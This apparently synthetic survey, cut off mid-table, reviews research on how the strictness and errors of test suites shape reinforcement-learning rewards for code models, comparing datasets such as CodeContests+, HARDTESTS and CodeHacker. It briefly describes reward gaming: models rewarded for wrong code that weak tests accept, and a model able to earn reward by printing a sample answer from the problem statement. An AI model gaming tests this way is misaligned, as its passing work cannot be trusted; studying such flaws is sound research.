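# How the strictness of test suites affects reinforcement learning for code

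## How a test suite becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with an automatic check, rather than a human rater, that decides the reward for each answer. When the answers are programs, the check runs them on tests. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce, and a problem's tests form its test suite. A program that passes the suite earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write such programs.

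The method rewards a program for passing the tests, but passing doesn't prove that the program is correct. A suite can accept a wrong program because no test triggers the bug, or reject a correct one because a test is wrong. Both errors are common, partly because researchers usually have to build the suites themselves. Competition sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder publish their problems but not their tests (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CodeContests+*). Submitting every program to a site's online judge, which runs the official tests and returns a verdict, would in principle avoid this problem. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *HARDTESTGEN* to check the quality of their own tests, but they considered it far too slow for computing rewards during training.

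### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four operations: sample, score, normalize and update. The steps below describe a round for code, with the test run spelled out.

1. The trainer draws a batch of programming problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 64 at a time.
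2. The model writes several programs for each problem. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Li and colleagues sampled 16 per problem; Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled eight.
3. A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, runs each program on the suite's inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones.
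4. The trainer turns the results into a number, the reward. Usually this is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
5. The trainer compares each reward with the others in the same group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
6. The trainer adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and programs with a negative advantage less so.

Most experiments on test quality carry out the comparison in step 5 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. GRPO computes

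advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The scale of the rewards drops out of this formula. Wang and colleagues pay +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, He and colleagues pay 1 and 0, and the advantages come out the same either way.

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The test suite therefore determines which problems produce a learning signal, as well as which programs are rewarded. If it rejects all eight programs in a group, the model learns nothing from that problem, even if four were correct. The same happens if it accepts all eight.

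### All the tests, or a fraction of them

There are two common ways to turn test results into a reward. Li and colleagues define both using the pass rate, the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the pass rate itself. A program that fails one test out of 20 gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.95.

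On hard problems, often no rollout passes every test, so a binary reward gives the group no training signal. Partial credit can provide one. To test whether this helps, Li and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with a binary reward and with a pass-rate reward, using 768 updates and otherwise identical settings for each, and scored them on held-out problems. The pass-rate reward was denser, with 47.2% of rollouts in the groups that produced a signal earning strictly between 0 and 1, but final accuracy did not reliably improve. On a single attempt, Qwen3-4B solved 46.4% of the held-out problems after binary training and 44.2% after pass-rate training, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored nearly the same with both, at 40.6% and 40.9%. With 16 attempts per problem, binary training produced better results in every comparison.

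Their explanation is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A brute-force program may pass all the small tests and fail only the largest, and so earn most of the reward, even though fixing it would require a different algorithm. A program with the right algorithm and one small mistake may fail almost every test.

The choice of reward also changes how much effect a single test can have. Under the binary reward, a program that fails any test gets nothing, so one test can withhold the whole reward from a wrong program or, if the test is mistaken, from every correct one. With partial credit, failing one test in a suite of 20 lowers the reward by only a twentieth. Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Zhang all use the binary reward to compare weaker and stronger suites, so a single test can determine the whole reward in their experiments.

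### The suite as a classifier

A test suite that gives a binary reward classifies each program as correct or incorrect, and it is sometimes wrong. Accepting an incorrect program is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. Counting these errors requires a more reliable verdict for comparison, which in practice comes from an online judge or a stronger set of tests, called the reference suite.

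| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall | Correct programs accepted ÷ all correct programs |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Wrong programs rejected ÷ all wrong programs |
| False-positive rate | Wrong programs accepted ÷ all wrong programs, or 1 − TNR |
| Precision | Correct programs accepted ÷ all programs accepted |
| Youden's index (J) | TPR + TNR − 1 |

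Wang and colleagues rate test suites by TPR and TNR, as does *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading programming competitions. Rad and colleagues use J, while He and colleagues report precision and recall.

A suite's strictness is the share of wrong programs it rejects, which is its TNR. A strict suite can still have incorrect tests. If every expected output is wrong, the suite rejects practically every program, so its TNR is near 1, but it is useless because its TPR is near 0. Under the binary reward, an additional test can only turn passes into failures. If the test is valid, it fails only wrong programs, so TNR rises or stays the same. A mistaken test also fails correct programs, which lowers TPR. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of a suite's quality, and *AetherCode* makes this point against earlier datasets that relied on it.

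Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the false-positive rate. When a program receives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, J is also the average reward for correct programs minus the average reward for wrong ones. A perfect suite has a J of 1. At 0, the suite rewards correct and wrong programs equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it rewards wrong programs more often. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, show that J is the factor by which grading errors shrink the training signal, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation introduces another factor. This result assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether a program is correct. Real suites break that assumption, since a wrong program that passes weak tests once will pass them every time the model writes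 it.

All these rates also depend on the programs used to measure them. *AetherCode* collected more than 30,000 human-written solutions, with at least five correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem, and had 67 competitive programmers write tests until the suites reached a TPR and a TNR of 100% on that collection. This is an unusually high standard, but a suite that rejects all of 20 randomly chosen wrong programs could still have a false-positive rate as high as 14% (the usual 95% bound). For this reason, *AetherCode* also had a team of experienced problem-setters audit the tests. A model in training will also write programs that nobody collected, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start of training and again at the end.

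### Where the errors come from

A handful of tests leaves most of a program's behaviour unchecked. MBPP, a beginner-level benchmark, has about three tests per problem, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older training set, are wrong.

A test suite without large inputs can pass programs that are too slow. Competition problems come with time limits, and a program that exceeds them counts as wrong. He and colleagues give the example of a tree whose edges have lengths, where the task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge. It finishes quickly on randomly generated trees because they are shallow, but on a tree that is one long chain, its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, and it runs out of time. The test writer therefore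 has to think of including a chain. Large tests are also awkward to produce, because a language model can't type out a graph with a million vertices and has to write a program that generates one. He and colleagues found that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of competition problems, had the right logic but were too slow for the official tests.

**Invalid inputs.** Most problems set constraints on their input, for instance that a graph has no cycles. If a test violates those constraints, a correct program may crash or print nonsense, and whether any program passes has little to do with its quality. Wang and colleagues identify invalid inputs as a source of both false negatives and false positives. CodeContests produced many of its tests by mutating existing inputs, and they found that only 67.1% of its generated tests satisfied the stated constraints.

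Tests can have wrong expected outputs, because suite builders normally get those outputs by running a reference solution, which may have bugs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another standard benchmark, are faulty. He et al. guard against this by running up to eight human-written solutions on every input and requiring two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

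Some problems have several valid answers, such as those that ask for any valid ordering or any shortest route. A test suite that compares the output with one stored answer will reject correct programs that give a different one. The remedy is a checker, a small program that tests whether an output satisfies the problem's conditions. In the dataset that He and colleagues built, 25.4% of the problems need special comparison code of some kind.

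Too few tests and missing large inputs make a suite lenient, while wrong expected outputs and missing checkers mainly make it reject correct solutions. Dataset improvements often fix several of these faults at once, so it is hard to tell which fix caused any change in the trained model.

### The same suite on easy and hard problems

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how often the model is right. A suite with a TPR of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 has a J of 0.85. If the model writes 2,000 programs and half are correct, this suite accepts 950 of the 1,000 correct programs and 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Of the 1,050 programs that earn reward, 950 are correct, so precision is about 90%.

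Now give the same suite harder problems, on which only 5% of the programs are correct. It accepts 95 of the 100 correct programs and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Precision is 95 out of 285, or 33%. Two thirds of the reward now goes to wrong code, although TPR, TNR and J are exactly what they were. In general, if p is the share of correct programs,

precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

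Restoring 90% precision on the hard problems would require cutting the suite's false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.6%, so that it passes roughly one in every 180 wrong programs.

The measurements by He and colleagues follow this pattern. The researchers used programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small model, to examine the tests in TACO, a training set whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. Precision was 96% on the easiest problems and 18% on the hardest group. For programs by the stronger GPT-4o, it was 63% on the same hard problems. The base rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weaker programmers also make different mistakes. In the study's sample, 30.0% of the wrong programs by language models failed for being too slow, compared with 14.9% of those by humans, and small tests are particularly bad at exposing slowness.

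The term also appears in work on generated tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to write unit tests with "reward precision" as the objective, meaning how accurately the tests identify and promote correct solutions.

### What a false positive does inside a group

Suppose the model writes eight programs for one problem. Two are correct, two have errors that a weak suite misses, and four have errors that any suite would expose.

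| Programs | Reward, weak suite | Advantage, weak suite | Reward, strict suite | Advantage, strict suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 wrong, missed by the weak suite | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 plainly wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the weak suite, four of the eight programs pass, so the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each program that passes gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each one that fails gets −1. Under the strict suite, only the two correct programs pass, so the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.433. The correct programs each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58.

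The weak suite reinforces two wrong programs that the strict suite would have discouraged. It also reinforces the correct programs less, because success looks more common than it is. As Zhang points out, a false positive and a genuine pass in the same group receive the same advantage. The update is still partly useful, since it discourages the four plainly wrong programs and reinforces the correct ones.

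Small changes to the group make the effect much better or much worse. If the group had contained no correct programs and one wrong program that the weak suite accepts, that program would get an advantage of about +2.65, and all the positive reinforcement for the problem would go to wrong code. A strict suite would have given every program in the group zero, so the problem would not have changed the model. False negatives can skew the advantages just as much. If a mistaken test rejects one of the two correct programs in the table and the strict suite is otherwise sound, the accepted program gets +2.65 while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the worst program in the group. If the test rejects both, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

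### What a fair comparison requires

The arithmetic gives only the direction of a single update. To find out how the suite affects the model's quality after hundreds of updates, someone has to train the same model twice with different suites. According to Zhang, both runs must share the problems, prompts, random seeds, sampling settings, optimizer settings and number of steps, and differ only in the suite used to compute the reward.

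The problems have to match because cleaning a dataset tends to remove bad problems along with bad tests, and either could account for an improvement. Even with identical problem lists, the runs will differ slightly, because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal, and the two suites will produce such groups on different problems. The starting model has to match because precision depends on it. Seeds matter because the effects may be small. With five seeds per suite, Zhang's 90% interval for the difference in accuracy was still more than a percentage point wide. The number of steps matters because a noisy reward may only slow learning down, in which case a gap early in training could close later. Gupta and Joshi ask for both the final and the best checkpoint for a similar reason. The sandbox and its time limits have to match because a slower machine makes correct programs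 time out, which creates false negatives unrelated to the tests.

It is better to score the finished models with a reference suite that is independent of both reward suites, on problems that neither run has trained on. An online judge would serve, or expert-written tests like those of *AetherCode*. The weak suite would accept the same errors that it rewarded in training. The strict suite has a similar flaw, because a model trained on it may have picked up its quirks, including any conventions that its mistaken tests enforce. Zhang, however, scored both sets of models with the same kind of automatically generated tests that supplied the reward in the stricter run, and his own audit found that some of those tests reject correct code. Any resulting bias would probably favour the stricter run. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies name the evaluation grader separately from the training one,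 and report a trusted reward alongside the reward used in training.

Researchers who have made or reviewed such comparisons disagree about how much the suite matters. Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues conclude that training with better tests produces better models. Work by Zhang and by Rad and colleagues supports the view that weak tests do little harm to a model's ability, because a suite that still favours correct programs over wrong ones mostly inflates the training reward or slows learning. Gupta and Joshi argue that the pattern of a suite's errors matters more than their rate, and that the most damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger.

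## The case that better test suites train better models

A model trained on a suite that makes fewer grading errors should write more correct code. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who replaced a dataset's tests with newly generated ones and trained the same model with each set. Wang and colleagues did this with CodeContests and called their version CodeContests+. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) each compared their own tests with those in TACO. In all four experiments, the model trained on the new tests scored higher.

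### How the researchers made the new tests

All four groups had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. They differ mainly in how they check that the inputs are valid.

Wang and colleagues split the work among several agents, each a language model that revises its output in response to error messages. One agent reads the problem, lists the constraints on the input, considers which mistakes contestants are likely to make, and writes a generator. It also writes about 20 commands that run the generator at different sizes and with different special structures. A second agent writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input meets the constraints. When an input fails, the validator prints the constraint that the input broke, and the first agent revises the generator. A correct solution then produces the expected outputs. A third agent writes a checker for every problem,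 which CodeContests had lacked even for problems with many valid answers. The validator is the weak point, because the researchers check that it accepts the sample inputs from the problem statement but have no automatic way to detect a constraint that the second agent has overlooked.

He and colleagues also use validators, but they put more effort into finding inputs that break plausible wrong solutions. A language model first writes a few small inputs directly. A generator then draws random inputs within the problem's constraints. If random inputs to a yes/no problem nearly always give "yes", the generator produces a separate set for each answer. Finally, the model lists some flawed approaches to the problem and writes generators meant to break them. One AtCoder problem gives a row of squares with varying heights and asks for the longest run of rightward steps that never go up. A naive program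 that restarts its count from every square passed the random tests and timed out only on an adversarial input of 100,000 strictly descending heights.

Fu and colleagues don't use a validator. For each problem they generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 extreme ones, run two known-correct programs on each, and keep an input only if the outputs agree. If the outputs differ, or a program runs out of time or memory, they return the error to the language model, which revises the generator up to three times. Two correct programs can also give different outputs because a problem has several valid answers, so those problems need a checker, and checkers were hard to write. On a sample of 700 such problems, the model's first attempts produced 334 working checkers, defined as those that passed more than 95% of 100 tests. After the model reviewed and repaired its code, the number rose to 426, which left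 about two in five problems without a working checker.

Ye and colleagues give the model two templates to fill in, one for a validator and one for a generator of basic, corner and complex cases. Depending on the model, between 52% and 76% of the generated tests pass validation. Running all of them on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so they cut each suite to about 20 tests. They ask models of different sizes to write wrong solutions, keep tests that catch them, and add the longest and shortest inputs. Other researchers build suites from observed wrong programs, but Ye and colleagues use wrong programs only to shrink an existing suite.

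### Which errors the new tests reduced

CodeContests+ improved mainly by accepting more correct programs, which does not make a suite stricter. Wang and colleagues took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million in total, and ran them on the old and new suites. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests accepted at most 10% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. Those suites were already so strict that they rejected nearly every program, mostly because of invalid inputs and missing checkers.

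With the new tests, nearly twice as many problems had both a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%. Little of this gain came from the number of tests. CodeContests averages 101 tests per problem, yet even the smallest version of CodeContests+, which averages 25, had over 80% more problems that met the standard. Adding more of the new tests kept increasing the number of such problems, up to the largest version, with 98 tests per problem.

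HARDTESTS reduced both kinds of error. The dataset had 47,136 problems when He and colleagues first described it, and 26,600 in their version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Between the two versions, the average gain in precision over older tests stayed at about 11 percentage points, while the gain in recall fell from 17.5 points to 11.0. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, He and colleagues now report an average precision of 79.2% for HARDTESTS, compared with 61.0% for TACO's tests. In the hardest group, the figures are 55.9% and 17.8%.

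In the first version's measurements on AtCoder problems, TACO's precision was already above 99% on the easiest problems, and the new tests mainly raised recall, from 77% to 99%. On the hardest problems, precision rose from 22% to 60% and recall from 68% to 95%. Some of the gain in recall came from better comparison code. One problem requires the quotient of two numbers within a small tolerance, and TACO's exact text comparison rejected a correct program for printing ten decimal places.

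Fu and colleagues report smaller improvements over the generated tests in CodeContests, with TPR rising from 89.1% to 91.4% and TNR from 84.3% to 87.8%. These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers labelled a program correct if it passed every test in a pool of the public tests, the CodeContests tests and their own, so no suite in the pool could reject a correct program and every TPR should be 100%. Something else must have lowered the reported rates, perhaps programs that ran close to the time limit. The measurement also leaves out TACO's tests, which the researchers compared with their own in training.

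Ye and colleagues measured only the share of wrong programs that the tests catch. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the test writer, their reduced suites caught 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. TACO's tests are weaker because almost 40% of its problems have five tests or fewer. But the researchers used the same method to produce the wrong programs for choosing the tests and for evaluating them, which probably inflates the new suites' score. They also don't report TPR, so some of the increase could come from mistaken tests that reject correct programs as well.

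### What changed in the trained models

All four groups scored their models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that sorts programming problems into easy, medium and hard. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning and then trained it with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples others in their place. They averaged the results of 15 attempts at each benchmark problem. The model trained on CodeContests+ solved 96.5% of easy problems, 81.2% of medium ones and 34.0% of hard ones. The model trained with the original tests solved 95.8%, 78.6% and 32.9%. Averaging over 15 attempts reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and the researchers don't report the number of seeds, training steps or training problems.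 They also don't report the model's score before reinforcement learning, so readers can't compare these gaps with the total effect of that training.

Wang and colleagues also don't make clear which problems the two runs used. In one place, they write that both runs used an identical set. In another, they describe training on CodeContests+HQ, the subset where the new tests have a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%, and on "the original CodeContests". If the sets differed, some of the gain could come from better problems. If both runs used the HQ subset, they had picked problems on which the new tests were known to work, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on typical problems.

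The old suites may also have hurt training mainly by leaving far fewer problems to learn from, since DAPO discards every group in which all the programs fail. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the old and new suites differed mainly in how they handled correct programs, although the paper introduces the experiment as a test of "unit test coverage", which is about catching wrong ones.

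He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems found in both TACO and HARDTESTS, with 32 rollouts per problem. They took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems in C++. The untrained model had a pass@1 of 38.5%. Training with TACO's tests lowered it to 37.0%, and training with HARDTESTS' tests raised it to 39.4%. The gap between the two trained models was larger with ten attempts per problem. The untrained model then solved 59 problems (56.2%), the TACO-trained model 60 (57.1%) and the HARDTESTS-trained model 68 (64.8%).

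On their conference poster, He and colleagues conclude from this that "bad rewards are worse than no RL". A fall of 1.5 percentage points, or between one and two problems out of 105, is weak support for such a broad claim, especially with no sign of repeated runs. The eight extra problems the model solved when given ten attempts are better evidence that the new tests helped, but they don't show that strictness was the reason, because the new comparison code came with the new tests and recall improved along with precision. He and colleagues don't break down these results by difficulty, so readers can't check whether the model improved most on the hard problems, where the test suite had improved most.

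Fu and colleagues tried to hold the number of tests fixed. They too trained Qwen3-4B, but with DAPO and 16 rollouts per problem, and for each problem they drew 16 tests at random, either from the existing tests or from their own. This rules out the explanation that the new suite won simply by being bigger, except on problems that had fewer than 16 tests to begin with. After 65 steps, the scores were as follows:

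- On easy problems, the untrained model scored 95.7%, the TACO-trained model 98.5% and the model trained on the new tests 98.6%.
- On medium problems, the scores were 66.9%, 69.7% and 72.3%.
- On hard problems, they were 21.5%, 26.0% and 27.5%.

Over the whole benchmark, TACO's tests raised the score from 54.1% to 57.3%, and the new tests raised it to 59.1%. TACO's older tests therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the new tests' gain.

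The two runs may not have used the same problems. Fu and colleagues computed the untrained model's pass rate under each suite, dropped the problems it never solved, and kept 3,000 for each run. A problem can pass this filter under one suite and not the other. They had also removed problems whose only public test appears in the problem statement, since a model could earn the reward by printing the answer given there. This was sensible, but it excluded some of the worst suites and so probably made the older tests look better.

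It is also unclear whether the two runs used the same sandbox. Fu and colleagues write that everything stayed the same "except for the test cases and sandbox system", which seems to mean that they changed the sandbox too. Elsewhere they write that they have not yet validated their new sandbox in reinforcement learning, so both runs may have used the older one. If the sandbox did change, the direct effect on the rewards was probably small. In a check with 100 tests per problem, the new sandbox passed 6,327 solutions and the old one 6,241, a difference of 1.4%. The researchers also don't make clear whether the run with TACO's tests used their new checkers.

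Ye and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment. They trained four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, two general and two specialized for code, using GRPO with four rollouts per problem. The runs they plot use 10,000 problems and last about 1,000 steps. For every model, training with the new tests gave a higher overall LiveCodeBench score than training with TACO's, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from medium problems, where scores were 1.6 to 3.3 points higher. Results on easy and hard problems were mixed, and one model scored 2.8 points lower on the easy ones. All four models also improved on HumanEval and MBPP, including the extended versions of both.

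The 3 to 5% gain in Ye and colleagues' abstract is relative to the untrained models. The choice of test suite made a much smaller difference. Training the general base model with TACO's tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 9.9% to 17.9%, while training it with the new tests raised it to 18.6%. The published averages across benchmarks show a larger difference for this model, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The average with the new tests is given as 56.7%, but the scores in that row average 53.9%, which reduces the lead over TACO's tests from 4.0 points to 1.2.

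### How a lenient suite can stall training

Ye and colleagues also looked at how poor test suites degrade training. They use a separate category, "slow positives", for correct but slow programs that pass small tests. They say a suite that accepts too much can also bring learning nearly to a halt.

To show this, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a dataset whose problems, solutions and tests all come from language models. On 10,000 random problems, the average reward quickly approached 1, which left the groups with almost no learning signal, as the overly strict CodeContests suites would. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%, and its average across benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.7%.

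A reward near 1 doesn't prove that the tests are at fault, however, because a model also earns it on problems that are simply easy. Ye and colleagues next selected 10,000 problems after filtering out those with few tests or low difficulty, and the LiveCodeBench score rose to 17.5%. Since the filter removed easy problems and thin suites together, either could explain the improvement. (The researchers write that this run still underperformed the baseline, but by their own figures it beat the untrained model on average.)

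In their last step, they kept the filter and replaced the tests with their own, and the score rose again, to 19.4%. Scores rose from 53.7% to 57.1% on easy problems, from 10.5% to 11.6% on medium ones and from 3.4% to 5.0% on hard ones. This is the cleanest comparison in their study, though the problem sets may still differ slightly, because the pipeline fails to produce tests for some problems.

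### Tests as a filter for training examples

Researchers can also use tests to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating solutions instead of earning rewards. He et al. tried this with the model's own solutions, a method they first called self-distillation and now call rejection sampling. They sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and selected 4,989 problems with at least one solution that passed HARDTESTS and at least one that failed. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on one solution per problem. The first copy trained on passing solutions, the second on failing ones, and the third on solutions chosen at random.

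All three copies got worse at solving problems in one attempt, at every level of difficulty. The untrained model's pass@1 was 38.5%, and it fell to 36.0% after training on passing solutions, 34.0% on failing ones and 32.8% on random ones. With ten attempts, training on passing solutions raised the score from 56.2% to 60.0%, while training on failing ones lowered it to 54.9%. Random solutions, some of them correct, gave a lower pass@1 than solutions that had all failed, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Because no copy was trained on solutions selected by TACO's tests, the experiment tests whether correct examples are better than incorrect ones but provides hardly any evidence on whether a better suite is worth having.

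With a stronger model as the teacher, filtering seemed to do more harm than good. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Training on all 46,600 solutions gave a pass@1 of 32.9%, compared with 25.2% for only the 13,000 that passed HARDTESTS. The full set did better on easy problems (83.7% against 77.1%), medium ones (44.6% against 29.2%) and hard ones (6.5% against 1.8%). The filter had removed more than 70% of the data, probably including most solutions to the hardest problems, so the comparison is between a large set with errors and a small set with fewer. He and colleagues conclude that the range of problems matters more than correctness here. Reinforcement learning can't skip the tests in this way, because their results are the only signal of which programs the model should repeat.

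### How much the comparisons prove

The best argument for this view is that models trained with the new tests did better than models trained with the old ones in all eight reinforcement learning comparisons that the four groups made, counting the KodCode experiment. If the suite made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The gains on medium problems are also similar across models of very different ability, at 2.6 points for Wang and colleagues, 2.6 for Fu and colleagues, and 1.6 to 3.3 for the four models that Ye and colleagues trained on TACO problems.

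But every group was testing its own pipeline, and a group that found no improvement would have had less reason to publish. None of the four reports includes repeated runs with different seeds. Zhang, whose small-model experiment suggests the opposite, ran five seeds per suite. With one seed, his 90% interval would have been over twice as wide, more than a point on either side, which is enough to cover several of the gaps in these reports.

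The gains are clearest on medium problems, even though the tests in HARDTESTS improved most on the hardest ones. A likely explanation is that small models rarely write a correct program for a very hard problem, so a strict suite rejects their wrong programs but leaves few correct ones to learn from. On easy problems most programs are correct, so there are few false positives to remove.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns strictness, because these experiments changed the inputs, the expected outputs and often the checkers together. They therefore support better suites in general much more than stricter suites in particular. He and colleagues had the tests they needed to isolate strictness better. On AtCoder problems, the small inputs that a language model wrote directly had a recall of 96% alone, about the same as the full suite's 95%, but a precision of only 55%, compared with the full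 suite's 86%. Training one model on each would have changed little except the share of wrong programs accepted, but they report reinforcement learning only with TACO's tests and with the full suite.

The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench in percent, with the old tests first and the new tests second.

| Comparison | Model and algorithm | Problems; steps | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Error the new tests reduced | Other possible differences |
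|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: CodeContests, CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | Not given | 95.8 → 96.5 | 78.6 → 81.2 | 32.9 → 34.0 | – | Mainly false negatives | Checkers, problem set |
| He and colleagues: TACO, HARDTESTS | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | About 5,000; up to 100 | – | – | – | 37.0 → 39.4 | False negatives on easy problems, both on hard ones | Checkers |
| Fu and colleagues: TACO, Klear-CodeTest | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 3,000; 65 | 98.5 → 98.6 | 69.7 → 72.3 | 26.0 → 27.5 | 57.3 → 59.1 | No measurement against TACO | Checkers, sandbox, problem set |
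| Ye and colleagues: TACO, Themis | Mean of four Qwen2.5 7B models, GRPO | About 10,000; about 1,000 | 57.8 → 57.6 | 9.9 → 12.2 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 18.5 → 19.5 | False positives; no figure for false negatives | Problem set |
| Ye and colleagues: filtered KodCode, Themis | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 10,000; not given | 53.7 → 57.1 | 10.5 → 11.6 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 17.5 → 19.4 | No measurement | Problem set |

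## Adding tests that catch particular wrong programs

The groups in the previous section mostly wrote tests by reading a problem and predicting which mistakes programmers would make. Other researchers find existing wrong programs that a suite accepts, write tests that those programs fail, and train a model with the strengthened suite. This comes closer to changing only how strict the tests are. Two of these projects start from CodeContests+, which was already better than the tests it replaced, so they help show whether improving a good suite is still worthwhile.

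### How the loop works

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) follows the basic method most closely. Its name comes from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it.

1. The researchers collect survivors, meaning wrong programs that the current suite accepts. CodeContests+ includes human submissions along with the competition site's verdicts, so they could look for programs that the site had rejected and the suite had passed. They found about 6,000 cases in which the two verdicts disagreed.
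2. A language model reads a survivor and looks for its weak point. It can run the program on small inputs to test a guess, or use Python to work out, for instance, whether a value will overflow a 64-bit integer. It then writes a generator for an input that should break the program.
3. A validator checks that the input obeys the problem's constraints, and a known-correct program supplies the expected output.
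4. The researchers keep the test if the correct program passes it and the survivor fails.
5. If the survivor passes, the language model sees the result and tries again, for up to five turns. The successful tests join the suite, and the loop can restart with whatever still gets through.

With GPT-5-mini as the language model, this method broke 51.4% of the programs it attacked. With DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.8%, but only 23.8% when the model's reasoning mode was off. Bugs that a decent test suite misses therefore seem hard to expose.

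A faulty validator or checker would spoil the new tests, so Shi and colleagues test those first. The language model writes illegal inputs that the validator should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept, then rewrites the validator after each failure. One validator in CodeContests+ rejected memory blocks of size 1, although the problem allowed them, so no test could include one. The checkers are tested and revised in a similar way. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, and they found no invalid tests among the 600 finished ones they inspected.

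Three other projects change the loop in ways that affect what their results mean.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a method in which a language model writes deliberately faulty programs and the researchers keep those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. These programs aren't survivors, because the full suite already rejects every one of them. Under a binary reward, a new test that rejects them makes no difference unless it also catches wrong programs that the suite accepts.

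*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) revises the generator program instead of adding individual tests. GPT-5 edits the generator after being shown the wrong programs that the suite accepted and the correct ones that it rejected. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if TPR reaches 95% and TNR reaches 90%.

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model rewrite each problem into a harder one, then collects 64 attempts per problem from eight models. In each round, a language model writes some tests to break the most successful attempts and others to separate attempts with nearly identical results. It also writes the expected outputs, because the rewritten problems have no known-correct program to run. *EvolveCoder* discards tests that fewer than 10% of the attempts pass, since those are probably mistaken. But a test that separates programs may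 not separate correct ones from wrong ones. If its expected output is wrong and a fifth of the attempts share the mistake, the test is kept and rewards that mistake.

### A change almost entirely in strictness

The CodeHacker tests raised TNR substantially and left TPR nearly unchanged. On 1,000 problems where a plain comparison of outputs is enough, TNR rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while TPR fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. On 1,000 problems that need a checker, TNR rose from 84.0% to 96.1%, while TPR fell from 96.6% to 96.4%. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from both suites and used the same repaired checkers, so the suites differ only in the added tests. The new TNR figures are probably overstated, though, because the programs used to measure them appear to include the ones that the tests were written to break.

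The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, once with CodeContests+ and once with the strengthened version. Both runs used Codeforces problems and a binary reward. They evaluated the models on 287 LiveCodeBench problems from AtCoder, a separate site. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of problems solved in one attempt:

| Difficulty | Untrained | Trained with CodeContests+ | Trained with added hacks |
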